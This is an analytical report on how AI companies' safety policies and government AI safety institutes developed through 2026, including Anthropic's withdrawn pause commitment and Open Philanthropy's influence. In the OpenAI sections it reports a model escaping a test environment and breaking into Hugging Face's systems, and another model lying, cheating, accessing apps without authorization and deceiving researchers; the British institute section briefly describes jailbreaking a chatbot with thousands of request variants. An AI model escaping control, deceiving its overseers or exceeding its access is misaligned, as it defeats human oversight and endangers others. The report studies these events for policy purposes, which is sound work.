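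The argument is sound but limited. It fits Anthropic's trouble in ruling out the researcher threshold, but it shows only that Anthropic should not judge its own thresholds under such pressure. The company could have kept the commitment and let outsiders judge. The argument also depends on pausing being impossible in the same way as state-proof security, when pausing is possible but very expensive.

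Many critics in the AI safety field had taken the pause to be binding. One reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Another objection was that a company that can rewrite its promise whenever it likes has not really committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, that his earlier essays had recommended escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

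The documents mostly support the critics' view of the impression Anthropic gave. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 did so again seven months later. Someone who read only the opening of either would have had no reason to suspect an exception. Karnofsky has a better case about the text itself, since by then a footnote did contain an exception. It is fair to conclude that the promise was never as strong as Anthropic made it sound, and that the company benefited from the misunderstanding.

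Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They valued the Risk Reports because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in a structured way. However, Anthropic still writes its own goals and grades its own progress, and it must get an outside review only in narrow circumstances. They thought it could easily have promised more by itself, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argued that if, as Anthropic reasoned, only regulation can solve the problem of competition, the company should have been campaigning for regulation much harder.

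### After version 3.0

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times without restoring the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of its board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which partly answered the complaint that Anthropic was grading itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the same structure of industry recommendations, Roadmap and Risk Reports.

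According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met a Roadmap goal nearly three months early by building its own system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. It measured the system against the combined findings of hundreds of outsiders who had competed for rewards. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

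In November 2026 Anthropic reached a much more important threshold in its policy, the one for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Version 2.2 of the policy would have required security capable of stopping a state for a model with this ability. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

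The old policy would not necessarily have forced a pause. It applied to individual models, and Anthropic did not think its newest one, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. But less than nine months after withdrawing its strongest promises, the company had come close to the situation they were made for.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs

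OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It reduced four risk levels to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. The framework still requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical.

Google DeepMind qualified its promises a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described security levels as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. But in September 2025 it expanded the framework, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some models used widely inside the company.

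Over about sixteen months from October 2024, all three companies made their most demanding promises depend on what their competitors did. There is no documentary evidence that they agreed to do this. Facing the same competition and knowing each other's texts is enough to explain why they all did it. The retreat therefore looks at least as emergent as the spread of the policies.

OpenAI then found that it needed stricter rules. In July 2026 one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to notice, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not used monitoring tools that could have detected the model's intentions, because it had underestimated the model. OpenAI introduced protections that went beyond the Preparedness Framework and began rewriting it, as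 Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This would move the check from release to training, where the Hugging Face incident had shown that the danger could begin.

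### Stopping without a promise to stop

The best evidence that a threshold can stop a developer comes from the same summer. In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, its next model. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold afterwards. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to more of its training, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it took to run the monitored models.

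On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first to reach Critical, which required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released it that month. The threshold therefore delayed the model and changed how OpenAI handled it, but did not prevent its release. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused, because the Hugging Face incident would have alarmed the company even without a written policy. Some observers also suspected that a company might blame safety for a delay when a training run was going badly, which outsiders cannot easily check.

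OpenAI's decision four weeks later not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned had less to do with thresholds. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, announced on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

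This is a clear case of a company's internal standards stopping a release, but those standards concerned how the model behaved, while threshold policies mostly concern what a model can do. News reports did not connect the decision to the Preparedness Framework. The commercial loss was also limited, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a company would particularly want to look careful. These circumstances don't invalidate the test results, but they make the case weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if stopping meant falling behind.

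Anthropic also paused, nine months after it dropped its promise to do so. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company's policy no longer clearly required one.

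A six-week pause is a real setback when, as Amodei pointed out, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Earlier that month, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters, and several of its researchers had publicly broken with it. This pressure may have influenced the company more than anything in its policy.

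The pauses of 2026 weaken the argument that stopping is never viable for a single developer. They do not fully replace the promise, because with a promise outsiders know in advance what should make a company stop, and they can protest if it carries on. When a company pauses at its own discretion, outsiders cannot tell whether it should have paused sooner or has resumed too early.

Anthropic now wants the law to require what the company no longer promises to do alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects halting AI development altogether, but proposes federal legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The proposal answers GovAI's complaint that the company was not campaigning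 hard enough. It also follows the sequence Karnofsky had in mind, from company practice to law.

The table sets out where each part of the policies stood in early December 2026.

| Part | In law | In the companies' own policies |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Required in California, and in New York from January 2027. In Europe, signatories of the Code give theirs to regulators. | Twelve companies had published one by March 2025. |
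| Testing | The EU Code requires tests, usually with outside evaluators. California requires developers to describe their tests and carry them out. | The leading developers kept it, though Anthropic tests less often than it first promised. |
| Specific safeguards | No law lists the safeguards for a given threshold. The EU Code requires enough to make the risk acceptable. | Anthropic kept those already in place and stopped specifying them two levels ahead. OpenAI added monitoring during training. |
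| Security against states | No law names this standard. The EU Code requires a goal suited to the attackers a developer expects. | Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned it into a recommendation for the industry. |
| Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Measure 4.2 of the EU Code requires it, by the developer's own criteria. Newsom vetoed a similar duty, and New York removed one. | Anthropic withdrew the promise but paused in November. OpenAI still requires safeguards during development at Critical, and paused some training in August. |

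## How government safety institutes were founded and copied

Laws such as SB 53 are hard to enforce unless somebody in government can tell whether a developer's safety tests are any good. At the start of 2023, hardly any government employed people who could. Three years later, Britain, nine other countries and the European Union each had a body for testing advanced AI or studying its risks. Most followed the example of Britain's institute, which had itself started with a rather different job.

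### Britain in 2023

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that companies use to build other products. The government promised to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, and ministers compared the taskforce to the one that had bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines. The new taskforce was meant to work on safety, find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. The government did not propose a permanent body to test American companies' models.

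In 2021, Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. In June 2023, Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of Britain's two main parties, published a report proposing a national laboratory called Sentinel to research and test advanced AI.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, wanted to go much further. In a Financial Times essay eleven days before the taskforce was announced, he urged governments to slow the race towards "God-like AI" and to confine the most dangerous research to a highly secure facility. On 18 June the government made him the taskforce's chair.

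That appointment probably shaped the taskforce more than any policy document did. In the taskforce's first progress report, on 7 September, Hogarth wrote that the department had employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. Since then he had recruited more researchers and an advisory board that included Bengio and Christiano, and had arranged to work with ARC Evals. The taskforce had also changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce and now mainly evaluated risks. Critics have claimed that people connected to one funder steered this change.

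Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued for a permanent institute in a speech on 26 October. He did not want to rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that governments did not yet understand. He said the state should first learn to test the models itself rather than rely on companies to assess their own. More than 100 civil society groups and experts objected in an open letter that his forthcoming summit favoured companies and speculative dangers over people whom AI was already harming.

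The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on the second day.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the taskforce had become the institute "as of today." The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The taskforce's work on public services and British AI capabilities went back to the department. The government promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

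In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak traces the institute to a 2023 meeting at Downing Street, where Altman, Amodei and Hassabis told him that AI was progressing faster than even they had expected. That meeting was on 24 May, a month after the government announced the taskforce. It may well explain why Sunak became interested in safety, but not why Britain already had £100 million and a team-in-waiting to devote to it.

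On the public evidence, nobody in government was planning a permanent testing body in April, but by late October the prime minister was deliberately creating one. The idea had been available since at least 2021, but during those six months the taskforce came under new leadership and the prime minister became more alarmed.

### A testing body without powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British institute with those that the United States and Japan founded soon afterwards. All three are technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. They deal with the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. Evaluations are their main activity and support their research, their work on standards and their cooperation with other countries.

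The founding paper for Britain's AI Safety Institute described it as "not a regulator". The institute would not decide whether a company could release a model, or certify models as safe. It aimed to give ministers and companies better information and an early warning of the worst dangers.

An institute like this is easy to copy, mainly because it needs no new law. Britain quickly converted its taskforce into one, and the United States put its institute inside an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has regulatory duties, and the EU first had to pass the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. The office opened in early 2024.

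Companies also had little reason to fight a body that could not stop them. The UK government's launch-day announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included approving statements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of these companies later opposed or tried to soften bills that would have bound them. Governments that disagreed about regulation could still agree on testing, because setting up an institute did not commit them to anything further.

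Araujo and colleagues add that the institutes benefited from being small. A regulator needs procedures to ensure it treats everyone fairly, and these slow it down. An institute that only tests and advises can avoid most of them, which helps it recruit researchers who would not normally join the civil service. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined the British one.

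Companies can refuse to cooperate with an institute that has no power to compel them. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute access to models before release, although they had agreed at Bletchley to such testing. Access improved that summer, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Araujo and colleagues think companies cooperated partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused. If so, an institute without powers still depends on the possibility that the government will regulate later.

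### Who copied it

The table lists the institutes in roughly the order governments announced or designated them. Several budgets cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

| Place | Date | Host body | Budget | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million for the taskforce; £360 million of government backing by May 2026 | None; companies choose whether to give access |
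| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | $10 million a year | None; companies choose whether to give access |
| European Union | Early 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | $37 million to set up the original centre in 2022 | None |
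| Canada | Funded April 2024, opened November 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development | C$50 million | None |
| South Korea | Announced May 2024, opened November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unclear | None |
| France | January 2025 | Several existing state bodies, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Unclear | None of its own |
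| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Unclear | None |
| China | February 2025 | An association of universities and research institutes | Unclear | None |
| Australia | Announced November 2025, opened 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | None |

The institutes are less alike in practice than their formal descriptions suggest. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues found that only Britain had published significant work on evaluations. Japan had announced that its institute would use other institutes' findings rather than do its own research and development. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute. France coordinated existing bodies without creating a new legal entity.

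China's body differs most from the British model. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the institutes. It serves mainly as a point of contact for foreign officials and researchers, while its members carry out their own research. The earlier Chinese AI Safety Network tried something similar, but according to Araujo and colleagues it lacked strong government links.

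The number of institutes therefore depends on what counts as one. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with a similar organization, one more than the table lists without the European Union. The New York Times' list includes China and India but leaves out South Korea.

### Why governments wanted one

Imitation best explains the form these bodies took. Several governments chose the name "AI Safety Institute" when they could have called them laboratories, offices or inspectorates. Australia chose it in November 2025, after Britain and the United States had both stopped using it. In 2025 Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia's institute opened the following year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organize the visit,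 told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template. She helped spread that template, so she might overstate its influence, but she was well placed to see it. Several institutes now use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations.

The American institute fits this pattern less well. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it in London on 1 November 2023, a day before Britain launched its own and only six days after Sunak's speech, which is too little time to design a government institute. Britain announced a partnership with it on 2 November, so officials in the two countries must have been talking beforehand. President Biden had also signed an executive order on 30 October that told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, and NIST needed staff who could do that. The United States probably took the name and the general idea from Britain, but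 it had its own use for an institute.

Harris's timing also suggests that governments were competing for standing. The United States had most of the leading developers, and the summit would have been awkward for its government if only Britain had a plan for testing their models. Sunak had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and the government's announcement in November called the institute the world's first. Japan had led the G7's talks on AI in 2023 and had a position to maintain. Concern for standing is the most likely reason for founding an institute with little testing capacity of its own, because membership of the group lets a government join discussions about models that other countries build. China's association is the clearest example.

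Summits explain many of the dates. Apart from Britain, seven of the nine countries announced, designated or opened their institutes within two weeks of an AI summit or of the first meeting of the institutes' international network:

- The United States announced its institute during the Bletchley summit.
- Singapore designated its centre on 22 May 2024, during the second summit in Seoul.
- Canada and South Korea opened theirs on either side of the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November.
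- India and France announced theirs on 30 and 31 January 2025, shortly before the third summit, in Paris, which France hosted and India co-chaired.
- China's association introduced itself in Paris during that summit.

A summit gives ministers an audience and a deadline for having something to announce. It can speed up a project already under way, as in Canada, where the government had budgeted the money seven months before the institute opened. These deadlines were much weaker than the one companies accepted in Seoul for publishing their safety frameworks, because no government had promised to have an institute by a particular summit.

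Domestic need is easiest to see where an institute's design differs from Britain's. The European Union needed an office to enforce its own law, which it had been working on since before ChatGPT existed. India chose a network of universities and other institutions, with an emphasis on its own languages and social conditions. Britain had a need too, because outsiders could seldom check the companies' own tests. But a country with no leading developer and little leverage over those abroad has less use for a full testing laboratory, which may be why so few countries built one.

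Most governments seem to have had more than one of these motives. The evidence suggests that they copied the model from existing institutes and timed their own around the summits. The spread was largely emergent, at least at first. In its founding paper, Britain planned partnerships with other countries but did not ask them to set up institutes. By May 2024, though, Britain and its partners were promoting the model, and later adoptions were more deliberate than the first few.

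### The international network

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to an international network of institutes. The institutes were meant to share methods and, where possible, results, so that a developer would not face different tests in every country.

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. Countries could join without an institute, as Australia and Kenya did.

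The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, which tested Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download from Meta. The tests covered its general knowledge, performance in several languages and tendency to make things up when summarizing a text. None of these is a catastrophic risk; the exercise was meant to show whether different institutes could run the same test and get comparable results. Small differences in method turned out to affect the results. Later exercises tested AI agents, which are harder to test consistently because they take many steps and use other software.

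In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped the word "safety," which had already disappeared from the names of the network's two largest institutes. It also fairly described the members' joint work, since the network had never had the authority to set a common standard or decide what should happen when a model failed a test.

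### New names in Britain and the United States

The Paris summit in February 2025 focused much less on catastrophic risk than the first two. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, argued in his speech against excessive worry about safety. Three days after the summit closed, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

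Kyle presented the change as a sharper focus on crime and national security. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer address bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its scope, because the founding paper had listed societal harms, including biased outputs and discrimination, among its four priorities for evaluation. The institute kept working on the other three: dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control.

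The AI Security Institute also continued some research on society under its new name. It published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and The New York Times described it in May 2026 as still working on the manipulation of human behaviour. The British renaming changed little for people concerned about catastrophic risks, but it confirmed the complaint for the groups that had objected in 2023 that the government was ignoring present harms.

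The American change went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's first director had left in February. Lutnick linked the old approach to censorship and unnecessary regulation. He told the centre to help American companies as well as test their models, and to resist foreign rules that his department saw as burdensome. It was also to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine the AI of foreign rivals.

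The centre's published work soon reflected this. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable than leading American ones, and that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre also continued to test American models under the voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with its predecessor in August 2024. The administration had rejected the old institute's name and much of its purpose, but it kept the testing, which companies found useful.

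In the autumn of 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It probably did so because President Trump had just told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

### Britain as a model in 2026

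By May 2026 the British institute had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Most could earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many had turned down far more from AI companies. The New York Times watched four of them get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of variations of the request until it supplied a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them.

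The institute had found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested. In its tests of what models could do for attackers, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had recently completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in far less than the 20 or so hours a skilled person would need. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

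The New York Times called this work a blueprint for other governments and reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that were partly similar to the British approach. The word "blueprint" best fits the idea of putting technical experts inside government. Few of the copies have anything like the British institute's money, staff or access to models, which would be hard to reproduce by copying its structure.

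Even the original institute had important gaps. Companies did not tell its researchers how they trained their best models, and the institute shared much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Its authority depended on its usefulness to companies and on the British government's good relations with the United States, where most of those companies are.

### Seventeen days without access

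In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico, reported that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The subtitle of Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies."

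Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Either American pressure had begun earlier, or the institute's access was already less secure than it looked in May.

The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models. The institute was also helping the government plan for serious incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster than the emergencies that existing plans cover.

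The interruption was short, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They wanted it to do more work that did not depend on seeing models early, such as setting requirements for British testing companies and researching ways to verify developers' claims. That would make it more resilient but less distinctive, since its early access is a large part of what other governments envy. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

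The American centre had the opposite problem. It plays a part in the administration's system for testing models before release, and the developers are within reach of American law, but it had become small and unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. Its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

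The White House also took closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because officials had found it difficult to coordinate with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News, critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published evaluations, outsiders will struggle to tell whether findings have been altered or suppressed.

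Governments can found an institute without legislation, and they can rename, move or close it just as easily. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the American centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The British institute is still a directorate of a government department.

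## The case that the strategy was planned

Some critics believe that a small group with one very rich backer chose the AI safety field's course. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky shared a house with two of the funder's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano founded the nonprofit where METR began, advised Britain's taskforce and then joined the American safety institute. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, advised METR's founder, helped design capability-threshold policies and later joined Anthropic. All four practices are linked to members of that household or their close associates.

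These facts make a plan more plausible than it would be if people in the field were strangers. But people who know each other well often have no common plan, or have several conflicting ones. A plan with a date on it, carried out with the group's money or people, would be much better evidence.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted from OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI paid $10 million a year for three years. Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that it was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and future policy problems. OpenAI had approached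 Open Philanthropy first, to ask about funding for safety research.

Open Philanthropy intended to influence the wider field. It thought that companies like OpenAI and DeepMind would probably be essential for creating places where people could do safety research, and that working closely with one would increase the amount of such research there and elsewhere. This was a plan to encourage something like safety teams, made at a known date by a funder with the means to help. It came too late to explain the first teams, because OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety researchers by 2016. It may have helped OpenAI's team grow, but board discussions are private, so it is hard to tell what Karnofsky's seat on the board changed.

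Open Philanthropy did not mention outside evaluators, capability thresholds or government testing bodies in its published reasoning. It wrote that it was very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and that much of its other AI funding was meant to build "a general field and culture" able to react to many possible futures. This is close to what Mintzberg and Waters called a process strategy, in which leaders choose people and structures and leave the content to others. The published reasoning is good evidence that the funder had no detailed plan in 2017, but much weaker evidence about 2022, when AI had advanced a great deal and the funder could have formed one.

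### Counting the money

A public dataset from 2026 gives a rough idea of how dominant the funder was. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, each with a source and a confidence rating, and covers 129 actors and 18 areas of work. The events include 79 grants and government budgets worth about $764 million.

| Source of money | Recorded total |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million |
| Other philanthropic funders | $239 million |
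| Governments | $339 million |
| Companies' joint AI Safety Fund | $9 million |

The compiler concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. This can only be true of new money, since philanthropy is still ahead in the dataset's totals for the whole period. But those totals understate both sides. Open Philanthropy's own annual totals add up to about $305 million, which is more than the itemized figure because the itemized list omits many of its grants. The dataset lists $159 million for Britain's institute and a related research programme, while The New York Times put the government's backing for the institute at about $480 million. With both corrections, governments lead by roughly $660 million to $540 million.

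These figures mix money that funders have paid out with budgets that governments have only announced. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may well be the largest sum. The compiler warned that the number of events listed for each year mostly reflects how hard he looked. He searched recent years in far more detail than the period before 2015, which accounts for part of the apparent surge in activity after 2023.

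In the 2010s a single donor could have set the field's direction by deciding what to fund, but governments later founded safety institutes with their own money. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants don't suggest a plan to build up evaluators either. The dataset lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, of which Open Philanthropy gave $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy had given about $25 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted.

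This evidence is useful but incomplete. The evaluation total leaves out the roughly $17 million that METR received through the Audacious Project, a serious omission from a list of that size. It would also leave out any general grant made to the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 because it had begun advising several major donors besides its original backers, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. The new donors have probably done little to dilute its influence on AI safety, since most of the $300 million they had given so far went to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

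### Fellows in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

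Open Philanthropy also funded the think tanks that Congress consulted. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the Georgetown centre's first director and then worked in the Biden White House. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board.

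Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the funder was "planting various people in various places." He and other critics feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the people it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also promised ideological diversity, so candidates did not have to share its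 beliefs, but it clearly hoped to attract sympathetic people.

Funding for the programme continued in 2023, when Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people in AI safety belong to it.) Founders Pledge, another funder, noted with approval in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

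The best evidence against a master plan is what members of this network asked Congress to do. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a detailed proposal to require licences for advanced AI, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. This push for licensing is the closest thing in the Washington reporting to a dated plan with money and people behind it, but licensing is not among the four practices, and Congress did not adopt it. People close to the funder also disagreed about it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners."

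The network's role in the American safety institute is harder to rule out. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that RAND had heavily shaped President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave NIST a reason to hire testing staff. If the report is right, people Open Philanthropy funded helped create the demand for an institute. That does not show they proposed one, and the general idea probably came from Britain.

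### Advisers in London

Politico also claimed that researchers connected to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) examined the advisers' connections one by one. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had helped get a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Yoshua Bengio's research institute in Montreal, which had also taken about $10 million from Google. Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, had co-founded a company whose investors included two of DeepMind's founders.

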